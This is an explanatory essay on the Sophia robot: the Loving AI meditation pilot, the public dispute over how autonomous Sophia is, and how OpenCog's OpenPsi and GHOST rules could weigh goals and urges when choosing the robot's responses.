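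The script controlled the pace of the exercises. Sophia gave an instruction, paused, and continued after a set time or when the participant spoke. In the second-to-last session, the robot failed to continue after a pause and was silent for eight minutes, more than half the planned length of a session. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, was watching the transcript from the hallway and tried refreshing the browser page that controlled the robot. He then looked through the window in the door and saw the participant and Sophia facing each other with their eyes closed. The robot mirrored the participant's blinks, so its eyes had closed when he closed his. After some hesitation, Monroe prompted Sophia to continue.

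This participant later described a transcendent experience, and Monroe suspected that it might have been less profound without the malfunction. Nobody knew what had caused the silence. In Psi theory, the level of affiliation falls with time, so a long silence should give an agent a growing urge to make contact. In this case a person at a laptop restarted the conversation, though the fault might have kept any such urge from reaching the robot's voice.

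OpenPsi's contribution to the pilot is unclear. Goertzel and colleagues list their extended version of OpenPsi among the software behind the robot's intelligence, along with ChatScript, a system for writing scripted dialogue. But they left its "fuller integration" for the following six months. In 2018 Goertzel wrote that the pilot had used "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script", which was enough for its narrow task.

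These statements are compatible if part of the new model was running, perhaps to adjust Sophia's expressions, while the script supplied the words. But the pilot provides hardly any evidence about OpenPsi, because the script already determined which instruction came next and no group interacted with Sophia with the model switched off. It does provide modest evidence that people can enjoy meditating with a robot.

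### The dispute over Sophia's autonomy

A month after the pilot, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. AI ethicist Joanna Bryson told The Verge (2017) that the citizenship was "obviously bullshit". A commentary in Fortune (2017) objected that using robots for sensation and scaremongering makes life harder for everyone, and called for AI that solves problems in areas like health care and transportation.

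Quartz reports that when the television host Jimmy Fallon asked if Sophia was "basically alive", David Hanson, the company's founder, agreed. But Goertzel, then its chief scientist, told Quartz that the chatbot version pieced phrases together to suit the context without understanding everything it said, and compared it to Siri. He said there was real AI research behind the robot, but "it's mixed up with a lot of theatrically-oriented stuff as well." Experts who had reviewed Sophia's open-source code told Quartz that "chatbot with a face" was probably the best description.

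In January 2018, Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, called Sophia "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", comparing it to an impressive facade and a machine with someone hidden behind the curtain. Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* (2018) reports that Goertzel responded by criticizing Facebook for its role in spreading Russian propaganda. In a later post quoted by The Daily Dot, LeCun said Sophia was a puppet with no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says". His main complaint was that many people were being deceived.

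"Puppet" could mean that a hidden person chooses each line during the conversation, or that someone wrote the lines beforehand. The second meaning fits the timeline editor exactly and the chatbot to a large extent. The first doesn't fit the chatbot, because its software picked the replies. Monroe gave a prompt in the pilot to fix a problem, but the script otherwise ran by itself. LeCun had good grounds for his claim about understanding, since Goertzel had conceded much the same thing.

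Goertzel's better reply was about engineering. In a Verge interview quoted by National Geographic, he had said that none of this was AGI but that it was "absolutely cutting-edge" in combining perception, action and dialogue. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, similarly told Quartz that Sophia's biggest contribution was probably getting many humanlike components to work together, though others had built better versions of each one. This is a fair defense of the robot's design, but it doesn't rule out that the robot was reciting a script.

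Another defense, which one of Sophia's supporters gave to Business Insider, was that people wanted to relate to the robot as a character even when they knew it didn't understand them. The pilot offers some support for this, because all ten participants called the robot "Sophia" or "she", including two who felt uneasy about it. But this does not address LeCun's complaint, which was about people who did not know that the robot didn't understand them. In his 2018 article, Goertzel acknowledged the question of whether Sophia's makers had a duty to do more than post accurate information online, but he considered it peripheral.

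He also wrote that he and Hanson preferred to appear with Sophia in a mode in which they could not predict what it would say. This rules out a memorized speech, but it does not show that Sophia was autonomous. A chatbot that picks one of ten prewritten jokes at random is also unpredictable, even though it has no reason for its choice.

On its website, in a description written in Sophia's voice, Hanson Robotics claims that the robot has its own emotions, which roughly simulate human evolutionary psychology and various regions of the brain. OpenPsi is the obvious candidate for the source of these emotions, but the claim does not establish whether they influenced Sophia's actions.

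### Writing a rule in GHOST

In May 2018, OpenCog's developers began converting the Loving AI scripts from ChatScript to GHOST, which did include OpenPsi's method of selection. The record of OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018) shows changes until February 2019. GHOST is largely compatible with ChatScript. According to OpenCog, it could also take in visual information and control a robot's movements.

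A ChatScript author writes a pattern to look for in what the person says and a response to give if the pattern fits. GHOST turned the pattern into the context of a psi rule and the response into its action. The rule also needed a goal, which an ordinary chatbot script doesn't have. In plain words instead of GHOST's notation, a finished rule might look like this:

```
Context:   the person says "I feel sad" and their face is visible
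Action:    look concerned and offer a breathing exercise
Goal:      comfort the person
Strength:  0.9
```

Suppose a second rule matches any sentence that starts with "I feel". Its action is to ask the person to say more, its goal is to learn about them, and its strength is 0.6. If someone says "I feel sad", both rules apply. ChatScript normally tries the rules of a topic in order and uses the first one that produces a reply, so an author would put the specific rule first, and the robot would always answer "I feel sad" by offering the breathing exercise.

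OpenPsi would instead use the weighted draw that Leung described in the discussion ferrouswheel started. If the weight is simply strength times urge and both urges are 0.5, the specific rule has a weight of 0.45 and the general one 0.30. The robot then offers the exercise 60 percent of the time and asks the person to say more 40 percent of the time. If the urge to learn rises to 0.9, the general rule's weight becomes 0.54 and the robot asks the person to say more 55 percent of the time, so its needs would change the conversation.

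Someone converting an old script might not want that, because the original author meant the general question as a fallback and the draw would now select it in two out of five cases. To restore the old behavior, the developer could narrow the general rule so that it no longer matches "I feel sad", or set its strength close to zero. Either change would leave less of the choice to OpenPsi. GHOST may also have had its own way of favoring specific rules, though Leung didn't mention one.

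### How often there was a choice

Neither OpenCog nor Hanson Robotics appears to have published a count of the rules that applied to each thing people said to Sophia. The number probably depended on what the robot was doing.

Guided meditation leaves little choice about what to say next, because the instructions follow a set order. "Notice your breath" comes after "close your eyes", and a robot that picked a different instruction to satisfy an urge for novelty would be a poor guide. If the converted script kept the order of the exercises, only one rule would have applied at most steps, and the urges would not have affected the choice. The conversations between exercises could have offered more choice, because a remark such as "I had a strange dream" might match rules about dreams, feelings and the meaning of "strange".

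The developers wanted three or four animations for greeting people the robot recognized, and OpenPsi could have chosen among them, picking a nod one time and a lift of the chin the next. But unless an author gave the gestures different goals, a need for company could affect only whether the robot greeted a visitor, not which gesture it used.

Sight could have given the robots choices that a text chatbot lacks. If a second visitor entered while someone was talking, a rule for greeting the newcomer would compete with a rule for answering the speaker, and the two rules would naturally serve different goals. How often this happened depended on how many such rules people wrote and how busy the room was.

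### Where GHOST ran

In his 2018 article, Goertzel wrote that after years of work the team had recently got OpenCog working as a stable, real-time control system for Sophia. A larger round of meditation studies was under way at Sofia University in Palo Alto, with OpenCog controlling the robot. Conversion of the meditation scripts had begun that May, so these sessions probably used GHOST, in which case OpenPsi was selecting Sophia's rules.

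Goertzel described this as "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog". It let perception, action and language work together more flexibly than the pilot's software did. He did not mention needs. He listed better modeling of emotions and their effect on thinking among the tasks for the following year.

SingularityNET (2019), a project led by Goertzel that runs a marketplace for AI services, lists GHOST in its white paper as a dialogue engine under development for social robots. Osiris' *Plan*, which seems to be a copy of SingularityNET's text with another project's name inserted, gives a fuller account. It says the team had connected GHOST to HEAD and was using the combination on Sophia for research and development in its offices, social robotics trials and some public events. This is consistent with Goertzel's statement that most public appearances had used other software. A recording of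 Sophia on stage is therefore evidence about OpenPsi only if there is also a record of which system was running.

The same account describes adding "goal-directed structures" to the rules as current research. Each GHOST rule already had a goal, as every psi rule does. The new structures were meant to let developers build skills from smaller parts and let the robot converse more freely, so the existing goals apparently did not yet organize a conversation. The team next planned to replace more of the handwritten rules with learning, reasoning and OpenCog's attention system.

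SingularityNET also planned to give Sophia "a genuine model of mind for the first time" in 2019, meaning a model of the other person's thoughts, feelings and intentions. The robot would remember what it learned about someone from one session to the next, and its own emotions would respond better to the emotions it detected in the person. Without such a model, a goal like "comfort the person" is hard to pursue, because the software has no lasting estimate of how the person is doing and cannot tell whether the comfort worked.

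### Later robots and a missing experiment

OpenCog also powered a robot portrait of Philip K. Dick at the 2019 Web Summit in Lisbon, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep*. That description does not mention OpenPsi.

Hanson Robotics' list of publications includes a 2018 study of how OpenCog's attention shifts while it reads. A 2019 study, with Leung and Belayneh among its authors, applied Tononi's Phi, a proposed measure of consciousness based on the integration of information, to an OpenCog system as it read and conversed. However, no published trial seems to have changed a robot's demands or urges to see whether its behavior changed.

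The developers could have run such a trial without inviting anyone back, because they had recorded the pilot's conversations and, by 2019, had the scripts in GHOST. They could have given GHOST each remark from the ten sessions, along with the conversation up to that point, and repeated the draw many times with a low urge for affiliation and many times with a high one. They would have had to test each remark separately, because a different reply from Sophia might have changed what the person said next.

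The same runs would have provided the missing count of remarks that left more than one rule to choose from. That count would probably have been lower for the meditation script than for an open-ended chat.
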